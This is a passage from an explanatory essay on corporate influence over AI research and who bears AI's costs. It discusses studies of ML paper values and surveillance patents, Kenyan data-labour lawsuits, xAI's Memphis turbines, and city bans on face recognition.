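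Of the papers, 96% valued performance and 84% valued efficiency. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society, 17 mentioned one without explaining how the work was connected to it, and 15 explained the connection at least partly, four of them rigorously. One paper discussed how the work might do harm, and another mentioned the possibility.

Corporate ties became much more common over the decade:

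| Share of the highly cited papers | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| With an author employed by any company | 24% | 55% |
| With an author employed by a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| With any corporate tie, including funding | 45% | 79% |

Birhane and colleagues say this growth is "consistent with" values that concentrate power. For example, they found that researchers usually praised efficiency because it let them build larger models, which favours organisations with many computers. They found none who praised it for helping people with few computers.

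The counts show what successful papers emphasised, but they are poor evidence that companies caused that emphasis. More than half of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had no corporate tie, and almost all of those must have left out any mention of harm, because 98 of the 100 papers did. The omission may be due to page limits or to reviewers who reward technical novelty. Someone who proves a theorem about learning algorithms may also have no particular use in mind. The papers also predate 2020, when NeurIPS began to require statements about a paper's wider effects, so the figure of 1% doesn't describe papers written since.

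The growth in corporate ties also partly reflects the choice to study highly cited papers. Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019 had a corporate author. Among the most cited papers from 2018 and 2019, the share was 55%. Companies may get more citations because they direct the field's attention, but they also hire strong researchers and own the computers that large experiments need.

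A funder's interests don't always show up in the results, either. William Agnew, one of the six researchers, had a graduate fellowship from the US Department of Defense and later co-wrote a study that criticised the military roots of computer vision.

### From computer vision to surveillance patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced computer-vision research into patents. *Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. They collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the field's main conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any word from a list of words associated with surveillance.

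They also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. Nature Asia reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in this random sample extracted data about people. Those percentages don't apply to all 19,000 papers, because the researchers sampled only papers that a patent had cited, which are more likely than others to have practical uses. "Data about people" is also a broad category. Of the 100 papers, 35 concerned parts of the body, such as faces, 36 concerned whole bodies, and one concerned other traces of people's lives. Another 18 concerned places where people live or work, such as offices and roads, so a program that recognises furniture in a photograph of an office could count.

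In the larger collection, surveillance patents cited half of the 664 papers cited by any patent in the 1990s, and 79% of the 2,327 in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to 1,840. Most of this increase came from growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which rose by a factor of 3.5. The share of those papers cited by surveillance patents rose by a factor of 1.6.

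A citation doesn't prove that an inventor used the research, and companies never build many of the things they patent. A patent lawyer may also list security cameras as one of a dozen possible uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, got a much lower figure by classifying papers by task. It estimated that 5% to 8% of computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 were about visual surveillance, such as recognising faces or counting crowds. Both results can be right, because a paper on detecting objects isn't surveillance research by CSET's definition, but someone who designs a camera system may still rely on it.

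Kalluri and colleagues argue that such general language can hide what the research is for. Many of the papers they read counted people as "objects". One paper described its work as classifying objects and never mentioned humans, but the tiny print in one figure included the classes "person" and "person sitting". A search for words about people would miss such papers, so a count of declared surveillance research, like CSET's, may be too low.

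The study provides less evidence about money. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft as the top source of this research, followed by four universities: Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Kalluri's team also found that at 74% of institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, surveillance patents cited most of those papers. If company money were the main cause, we would expect a clear difference between institutions with and without it, but the study doesn't test for one. It doesn't compare racial groups either, and relates to race through uses such as police face recognition.

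### The fairness conference and its sponsors

Research on fairness may be more sensitive to company money, because its findings can hurt a product. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) notes that FAccT's 2021 sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, alongside several charitable foundations. At least nine members of the conference's steering committee worked for technology companies.

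Their main example is the study of seven pymetrics hiring models. Pymetrics funded the study and set its scope, and four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The lead researcher, Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Reviewers did not see the authors' names, which normally protects against favouritism but here probably hid the conflict of interest. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

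The paper disclosed all this, and Young and colleagues don't show that any of its results were wrong. They suspect that the company would not have allowed publication if the tool had failed, which is plausible but can't be checked. Their better criticism is that the auditors tested whether the models met the four-fifths rule without asking whether the rule was a good definition of fairness or whether the games predicted how well people would work.

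Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact among real applicants for some positions. This doesn't contradict the first audit, which covered a few models and how pymetrics had trained them. But it shows that an accurate audit can mislead if the company decides what the auditors examine. Bommasani's team still needed pymetrics's data, so researchers who refused all cooperation with companies could not have found the problem.

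Evidence from medicine is a reason to take the concern seriously. Young and colleagues cite reviews that found company-funded drug trials are more likely to favour the company's product, even when the methods are sound. Two studies of medical societies' annual meetings found that every company-sponsored presentation favoured the sponsor. Medical researchers can compare many trials of similar drugs, with and without company funding. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI audits, so we don't know whether the effect is as large.

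### Papers that companies pay for

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, provide the largest recent count. Working with two colleagues, they used the funders that researchers thank in their papers to classify 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The share with industry funding had risen from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. (This is far below the 79% in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* because it leaves out papers whose only tie is an author's job, and because it covers ordinary papers as well as famous ones.)

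| Funding | Papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 |

The gap in citations is large, but funding may not have caused it. Companies release widely used software and datasets, such as Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch, and researchers who use them cite the papers that introduced them. Companies may also choose people who were already well cited.

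Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages are unreliable. They match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by the number of papers in the group. Because a higher h-index requires more citations per paper, it grows more slowly than the number of papers when the spread of citations stays the same. The calculation therefore favours the smallest group, the industry-funded papers. They also say that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, based on a correlation of 0.133, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

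The evidence that industry money narrows research is weaker still. The title mentions "greater insularity", and industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none. Industry-funded papers sent 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. The works they cited were about three months newer on average. None of these differences is big enough to suggest that companies have taken over the agenda of these conferences.

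The figures may still understate companies' influence. Some researchers forget to acknowledge their funders, and free access to models or computers may not appear as funding. The data also exclude NeurIPS. Industry's share of conference papers may have fallen after 2020 partly because companies began to announce important models in reports on their own websites, without conference review.

### Telling influence from selection

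A company can shift a field's research without changing any researcher's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which funders support researchers whose methods and interests already suit the funders, and otherwise leave those researchers alone. Suppose 100 researchers study racial bias in hiring software, half working on correcting training data and half on who buys the software and why. Each publishes two papers a year, so the field produces 100 papers on each subject. A vendor then funds 20 of the data researchers, who can now publish four papers a year each. The field now produces 140 papers a year on data and still 100 on buyers. Every researcher is as honest as before, but a newcomer who reads the journals will think data is the more important subject. The funded researchers will also have better publication records when they apply for jobs.

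So if a company merely chose to fund a researcher who already held those views, that should reassure us about whether to trust the researcher, but not about whether money shapes the field.

The closest study of how company ties relate to research topics is about social media, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and similar journals. In 49% of them, an author had a recent tie to a social media company that the journal's rules would require them to disclose, but only 20% of the articles showed such a tie anywhere. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to fund research that blames users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that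 funding caused it, and companies may have had more useful data on users to share.

A comparison at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. The table gives invented figures for the share of researchers' papers that criticise companies' products.

| | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Funded researchers, if money changes them | 20% | 10% |
| Funded researchers, if companies select them | 10% | 10% |
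| Unfunded researchers | 20% | 20% |

The last column alone would show the same gap in both cases. Following the same researchers over several years would distinguish the two cases, although a researcher might drop an awkward subject *before* applying, to improve their chances. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company's grant with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be similar in other ways. This would require companies to release the names and scores of rejected applicants. The comparison would be better still if companies awarded some grants by lottery among equally good proposals.

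To find out whether companies select congenial researchers, someone would need all the applications to check whether critical proposals did worse than others of the same quality. If a public agency gave university researchers as much computing power as industry researchers have, and the gap in citations closed, then computing power would explain more of the gap than corporate favour does. These tests would not reveal papers that companies stopped before publication, as Google tried to do with Gebru's. Outsiders would need the companies' internal review records to find those.

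### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals begin with disclosure. Young and colleagues want a register of research funding covering whole laboratories and departments, because students often don't know where their pay comes from. FAccT began asking for more detailed disclosures in 2022. In social media research, voluntary disclosure has worked badly. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that should have been disclosed. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose a database shared between journals, with penalties including retraction.

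Disclosing funding gives readers reason to be careful but doesn't change what researchers study. The pymetrics paper disclosed its funding, but the company still chose the scope. It would help more if a regulator or an independent board chose the tests for an audit of a hiring tool and the auditors could publish whatever they found. Registering each study before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would make it harder to hide bad results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company with its own data could run the analysis privately first and register it only if it liked the results. They therefore also want laws that give independent researchers access to companies' data, with secure facilities to protect users' privacy.

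Young and colleagues also want activists and people harmed by AI to make up a much larger share of the conference's attendees, perhaps a majority, and they want sessions where these people can confront companies directly. These changes could raise questions that funded researchers avoid. Táíwò's warning applies here too, since the activists who can spend a week at a conference may not be typical of the people they represent. Paying participants, as Young and colleagues suggest for focus groups, would help a little.

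Individual researchers can act without waiting for new rules. Birhane suggests that people in computer vision refuse work on surveillance, protest together or move to studying the ethics of their field. Gebru's case shows that such actions can be risky when an employer objects, so refusal is safer for a tenured professor than for a student or a company employee.

None of these authors relies on transparency alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose completely separating universities from companies because researchers would lose access to useful data, and they ask governments to pay for more independent work. Gnewuch and Ruas want public computing facilities and salaries that can compete with industry's. But governments also have interests to protect. A state stopped the planned study of judges' bail decisions, and the US government has recently cut its support for research on misinformation.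 Having several possible funders makes it harder for any one of them to stop researchers' work.

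## Who gains from AI systems and who bears the costs?

Companies that fund AI research hope to profit from it, and some already do. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, reported revenue of about $216 billion and a profit of $120 billion for the year to January 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $201 billion and a profit of $60 billion for 2025. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so its accounts don't show how much it earned from AI. Some companies that build leading models were still losing money.

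Profits belong to shareholders, and in the United States share ownership differs greatly by race. In the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances for 2022, about 66% of White families owned shares, directly or through a fund or pension, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families. But the richest 10% of households hold close to 90% of all shares by value, so most White families gain little from Nvidia's profits either. Even fewer people control AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

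People who use AI also benefit from it, and patterns of use differ from patterns of ownership. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, about 70% of Black and Hispanic teenagers said they used chatbots, compared with 58% of White teenagers. In Kenya, people who prepare data for AI products can't always use them because some aren't available there, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*.

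### Data work in Kenya

People must sort and mark thousands of crime scene photographs before a model can learn to write an autopsy report. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP (2025) that he had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them, and that nobody provided mental health support. Content moderators do related work, deciding whether posts break a platform's rules.

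Technology companies usually buy this work from outsourcing firms or online platforms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux and Tighanimine, 2025) found it in 43 of the continent's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms, whose clients are mostly North American and European. Many of the workers are well educated. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) includes an interview with a moderator who had taught science to university students.

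The best-documented employer is Sama, a San Francisco company with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, reported that Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238, which is above the legal minimum. Sama says it bases wages on a standard living-wage method, but Fairwork found that Sama had left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. Some workers said they relied on loans. Sama gave no one a permanent contract, even after several years.

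Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. The researchers had previously given credit for promises and now wanted proof that Sama had kept them, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse. They could not confirm seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Sama did not let them visit its sites or survey its staff, so they interviewed only 32 workers, whom they found through unions, other contacts and social media. The assessment led Sama to raise its lowest salaries. After workers described unpaid meetings and corrections, Sama also agreed to count these as paid time.

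Pay elsewhere in Kenya may be lower. For WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), 57 data workers reported what they had earned in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Men averaged about $200 and women about $170. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs once WageIndicator adjusted for hours, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover living costs and work expenses such as internet access. The respondents were volunteers, and many feared losing their jobs, so the results may not be typical.

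Meta could easily afford to pay more. In April 2026 Sama said it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended their contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). If those workers all earned $238 a month, doubling their pay would have cost about $3.2 million a year, which Meta made in profit every half-hour in 2025.

Sama is in a weaker position, since a client can move to a cheaper contractor. Its late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more than local rates would "distort local labor markets". High wages can draw people away from jobs such as teaching. But Kanyugi told Computer Weekly that employers have little reason to raise pay because so many people are looking for this work. If so, a modest rise is unlikely to leave many schools short of teachers.

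### The Kenyan court cases

In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi. He says he earned about $2.20 an hour for reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. He alleges that job advertisements hid what the work involved, and that Sama fired him for trying to form a union. Sama denies his allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues.

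Meta says it never employed Motaung. His lawyers reply that moderators used Meta's internal systems and that Meta's software tracked their screen time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. The court will have to decide how much control a client can have over people's work without being responsible for their working conditions.

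A second case began in March 2023, after Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and closed its moderation business. The moderators say they were dismissed for organising. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both cases, so nearly four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether Meta owed him anything.

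Another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that represents tech workers, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter rules on outsourcing.

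The moderation centre has also allowed people outside Kenya to sue Meta there. Abrham Meareg says Facebook's algorithms amplified posts that identified his father, an Ethiopian professor, as Tigrayan before a group of men shot his father in 2021. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the court accepted the case because moderators were reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when Meareg filed it. Sama stopped that work three months after the filing.

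Kenya's government has sided with the outsourcing firms. Two months after the appeal ruling, it proposed a bill under which workers could sue a contractor such as Sama but not its client. President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that the lawsuits had "really bothered" him, and that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. Meta denies lobbying for the bill, according to *Kenya*, an account by the Dutch research group SOMO. Parliament was still considering the bill when Fairwork published its report a year later.

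Opponents of the lawsuits argue that Kenya will lose jobs if foreign clients are held responsible, as TIME's *Can a Big Tech company be sued in Kenya* reports. This is a serious concern in a country where many graduates can't find work. Journalists later traced some of Meta's moderation to Ghana. But the bill would have protected clients without requiring them to hire anyone. Meta left Sama in 2026 even though Kenya's government had done much to accommodate the industry.

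### xAI's turbines near Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. It is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood founded by formerly enslaved people. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 of them in 2025. The county health department had treated them as temporary, but that July it issued a permit for 15.

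xAI then put more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that these did not need permits either, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets citizens' groups take polluters to court. It counted at least 27 turbines, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help to form smog, which can make asthma worse. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged emissions as more than 5,000 tons.

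What residents breathe also depends on the wind and on how far away they live, so neither figure measures it. Memphis tested its air over two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the city had not measured ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analysed satellite data for TIME and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide around the first data centre had risen by 79%. Both findings could be right, because two days of tests can easily miss a peak, and a peak doesn't show what people breathe on an ordinary day. Year-round monitors near homes in Boxtown and Southaven would measure residents' exposure much better.

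The federal government took xAI's side. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). It later argued that the data centre was critical to military work (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). On 19 October, the court rejected the department's attempt to end the case. By 24 October, the department had filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

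On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She accepted that the state had told xAI it needed no permits, but said this did not bind the court, and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The NAACP, which still has to prove its case, wants her to order pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of 27 turbines separately.

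Local supporters emphasise jobs and tax revenue. In January 2026, xAI announced plans for another data centre in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's governor, Tate Reeves, valued the investment at more than $20 billion and promised hundreds of permanent jobs. Memphis has set aside a quarter of the city property tax it collects from xAI for the neighbourhoods near the pollution, within five miles of the first site.

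Tax revenue is usually a stronger argument for a data centre than jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical large data centre employs about 50 people full time, compared with about 1,500 at the height of construction. But Mississippi exempted xAI from several state taxes, so residents can't judge the deal by the size of the investment alone. Better pollution controls would reduce the harm to health while letting a city keep most of the tax revenue.

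### What an unbiased model would leave unchanged

If engineers built a model that made no racial errors and never demeaned any group, a Sama labeller who marked its training images would still earn the same wage on the same temporary contract. Correcting the model might even have required more of this work, since developers often reduce bias by collecting and labelling more examples. Clients would still write the instructions and, according to Miceli and colleagues, dictate what the labels mean.

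A chatbot that describes Black and White people with equal respect uses about as much electricity as one that doesn't, so correcting this bias wouldn't reduce emissions from the turbines near Memphis. A bias audit wouldn't reveal this kind of harm, because auditors compare a system's results for the people it describes or judges, and a data worker or a neighbour of a power plant may not be among them.

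### Race, income, land and law

Sama's workers in Nairobi and xAI's neighbours in Boxtown are mostly Black and mostly not rich. To find out whether race or wealth matters more, researchers have to compare people who differ in only one of them. The table shows invented figures for how often polluting sites end up in different kinds of neighbourhood.

| Sites per 1,000 neighbourhoods | Mostly White | Mostly Black |
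|---|---|---|
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 8 | 8 |
| Richer neighbourhoods | 2 | 2 |
| All neighbourhoods | 3.2 | 6.2 |

In this example, 20% of mostly White neighbourhoods and 70% of mostly Black ones are poorer. Mostly Black neighbourhoods host almost twice as many sites overall, but race makes no difference among neighbourhoods with similar incomes. If companies or officials also treated neighbourhoods differently because of race, the two figures in the first or second row would differ.

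In *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (2007), Robert Bullard and colleagues found that people of colour made up 56% of residents within three kilometres of commercial hazardous waste facilities, compared with 30% elsewhere. After accounting for income and education, they found that race still predicted where the facilities were. This is a reason to suspect a similar pattern with data centre turbines, but data centres have different needs from waste sites, such as fast network connections and a great deal of electricity.

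The world's largest cluster of data centres is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the United States, where fewer than one resident in ten is Black. Developers there pay millions of dollars an acre, so cheap land can't fully explain where data centres are built either. The county also collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them. Counting data centres is therefore a poor way to find out who bears the costs. A better study would compare neighbourhoods near large gas turbines with others with similar incomes, land prices and access to gas and power lines, and would record whether regulators demanded permits.

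*The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, comes closer to measuring costs. It models the health effects of air pollution from data centres and the power plants that supply them, and estimates that the burden per household in some low-income communities could be 200 times as high as in less affected places. This figure compares extremes, and because it groups places by income, it can't separate the effects of income from those of race.

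xAI's own sites suggest that regulation matters. Boxtown is mostly Black and poor. Southaven is better off, and only about a third of its residents are Black, roughly the same share as in Mississippi as a whole. In both places xAI found an industrial site, and officials let it run turbines without permits. Two sites are too few for a statistical test, and mostly Black neighbourhoods of Memphis lie just north of Southaven. Still, race alone would not have predicted both choices.

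In data work, differences between countries seem to matter more than a worker's race. American moderators of many races worked for Facebook through contractors and reported trauma. In 2020, less than two years after the first one sued, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 of them. Kenyan moderators had much the same complaint, but under a different legal system and with far less money.

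Sama's lowest salary in 2025 was 12% higher in Kampala, Uganda's capital, than in Kenya. If that was also true when Sama was thinking of moving to Uganda, lower wages can't have been the attraction. That would fit Ruto's explanation that Sama wanted to escape the lawsuits. To test that explanation properly, researchers could track data-work jobs before and after the 2024 appeal ruling. If jobs fell by 10% in Kenya but grew by 5% in African cities with similar wages, English skills and internet access, the 15-point difference would be an estimate of the ruling's effect. Researchers would need to check that no other change, such as new software, had affected Kenya more.

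### Does a focus on race hide class?

The political scientist Adolph Reed argues that people who measure injustice by racial disparities can end up accepting inequality as long as it is spread evenly across racial groups. By that standard, a society in which 1% of people own almost everything would be fair if the 1% had the same racial mix as the population. In *The Trouble with Disparity* (2020), Reed and Walter Benn Michaels point out that most of the difference in average wealth between Black and White Americans is between the richer half of each group. If the poorer half of Black families had as much as the poorer half of White families, 97% of the difference would remain. Closing that remaining gap would mostly benefit Black people who are already well off.

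Reed's argument applies well to the gains from AI. If Black families owned Meta's shares in proportion to their numbers, Sama's workers would earn no more. The argument also helps to explain the politics in Kenya, where President Ruto, who is Black, promised an outsourcing firm that nobody would sue it again. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers Association, complains in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that governments in poorer countries offer up their workers without fighting for protections. Although she and Ruto are both Kenyan, she wants higher pay from the employers he is trying to attract.

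Many scholars reply that race and class developed together. In *Black Marxism* (1983), Cedric Robinson used the term "racial capitalism" for an economy that has always relied on valuing some peoples less than others. In Kenya, the British colonial government took fertile land for White settlers and taxed African households, which pushed people into low-paid work. In American cities, segregation lowered the price of homes in Black neighbourhoods, and officials often put factories and power plants nearby. A company looking for an industrial site today may choose such a neighbourhood without considering race. Researchers who adjust for income and land price would then find no effect of race, because race influenced the choice of site through those two factors.

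This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a result like the one in the table would prove race irrelevant. But it doesn't show how much of a Kenyan labeller's low pay is due to colonial rule, or that xAI chose Boxtown because its residents are Black. Reed can accept the history and still argue that general remedies are best today. A requirement to count dependants when setting a living wage would help every labeller at Sama, and enforcing air permits would protect White residents of Southaven as well as Black ones.

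General rules can still fail workers whose position differs from their colleagues'. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that some of the moderators Sama dismissed had come to Kenya from other African countries and risked having to leave when they lost their jobs. Kenyan labour law gave them the same right to sue as their Kenyan colleagues, but they might not have been able to stay long enough to use it.

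## What the power-centred critiques would change in practice

Legal rights like those of the Kenyan moderators help only people who are able to use them. Supporters of the power approach therefore want to change who takes part in decisions about AI systems, preferably before anyone buys the systems.

### A city considers fraud software

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households, all either Black or White, and 400 of them each overclaim by $2,000 a year. A vendor offers software that picks 1,000 claims a year for investigation. In a trial on past claims, 300 of the 1,000 flags were correct. The software also wrongly flagged 700 honest households, made up of 360 of the 6,000 honest Black households (6%) and 340 of the 13,600 honest White ones (2.5%).

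A bias auditor would find this gap and ask the vendor to close it, whereas someone analysing power would first examine the contract. In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) recommend that developers ask "for whom?" and "who can be put at risk?" about each design choice. A city can ask the same questions about a purchase.

| | What a bias audit asks | What a power analysis adds |
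|---|---|---|
| Need | Does the software wrongly flag one group more often? | Would clearer forms or reminder letters prevent most of the wrong claims? |
| Money | Usually nothing | Who profits, and do they earn more when the software flags more people? |
| Inspection | Can the auditor get the data? | Can claimants, caseworkers and journalists find out how it works too? |
| Veto | Usually nothing | Can claimants or elected councillors stop the purchase? |
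| Ending | Does each new version still pass? | Who can switch it off, and on what grounds? |

The vendor wants $300,000 a year plus 15% of whatever the city recovers. If the city recovers $2,000 from each of the 300 wrong claims, it gets back $600,000 and pays the vendor $390,000. Investigating 1,000 claims at $200 each costs another $200,000. The city is left with $10,000, and 700 honest households have been investigated. The 15% share also gives the vendor a reason to flag more people.

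Inspection is harder, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to other people. Jin and colleagues showed neurosurgeons a brain scan with coloured patches marking the areas that most influenced an AI system's grading of a tumour. One called the patches "totally useless without text". Similarly, a caseworker who sees only a score and some coloured bars will struggle to tell a claimant why she is under investigation.

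Under both approaches, the city shouldn't sign if the vendor calls its software a trade secret and refuses to let outsiders test it. Without that testing, an auditor couldn't measure the gap and claimants couldn't contest the result.

The two approaches reach different conclusions if the vendor cooperates. Suppose it produces a new version that wrongly flags 214 honest Black households and 486 honest White ones, which is 3.6% of each group. This version passes the audit. Someone taking the power approach would probably still reject it, because 700 honest households would be investigated so that the city could gain $10,000. An auditor could make the same comparison, but no standard fairness metric requires it. If the software saved the city far more money, the comparison would favour buying it, and opponents would have to rely on the argument that claimants had no say.

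### Bans and refusals

A city can also decide in advance not to use a technology, whoever sells it. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, as Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021), a study of where cities have cameras, lists police bans in Boston and Portland.

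Three technology companies promised to limit their sales of face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon banned police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) cites a press report describing big technology companies as backing away from sales to police.

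There is little sign that voluntary moratoriums reduced police use of face recognition. Other companies supplied the software in the Detroit and British cases, and police could go on buying from them. A company can also reverse its decision. In 2019 Axon, which makes body cameras for police, followed its ethics board's advice not to add face recognition to them, but in December 2025 it began testing cameras with face recognition in Edmonton, Canada. Supporters of the power approach object to voluntary moratoriums because they leave the decision with the company.

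City bans bind the police more firmly, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got round the bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match.

Bans can also be short-lived. New Orleans adopted one in 2020 after its police admitted hiding their use of face recognition from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy campaign group. Virginia restricted local police in 2021 and undid this a year later. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the retreat to rising crime and to lobbying by developers. Reported homicides in New Orleans had risen by 67% in two years compared with the two years before, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban. (Homicides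 rose sharply across the United States in 2020, so the ban is an unlikely cause.)

That July the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition, with a judge's approval, to search for suspects in 39 types of violent crime, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). Politico later obtained records of the first year, in which police ran 15 searches, all but one for Black suspects. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Fifteen searches are too few to measure the software's accuracy, but they are not evidence that the ban had kept police from solving many crimes.

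Other evidence suggests that bans can do harm. In 2024, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, whose earlier study linked police face recognition to wider racial gaps in arrests, compared violent crime in 268 American cities. They found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted the technology, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. Departments may have made other changes at the same time, so the technology may not account for the whole decline. Still, a council that bans it should take seriously the possibility that some people will die as a result, and that in many American cities most of them will be Black.

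The reason a council gives for a ban also affects how long the ban lasts. Parthasarathy and Katzman, in *Bringing Power In*, observe that governments often justify bans by pointing out that the software works badly for marginalised groups. That reason no longer applies once the software improves, but an objection to constant surveillance of neighbourhoods that have long been subject to it still does.

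Residents can sometimes refuse a system themselves. In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, two Brooklyn apartment blocks with mostly Black tenants, applied to replace keys with face recognition. More than 130 tenants objected, and the landlord dropped the plan in November 2019. Unlike most people, these tenants could file their objections with a state agency whose permission the landlord needed, because their apartments were rent-stabilised.

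### Local approval of surveillance

Many American cities have rules that give all residents something like that opportunity when police want new equipment. The police must publish a report on what the equipment does, what it costs and how officers will use it. Residents comment at a hearing, and the elected council then votes. In some cities a commission of residents also advises the council. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) lists Seattle, Berkeley, Nashville and Cambridge among the places with such laws, which differ a good deal in what they cover.

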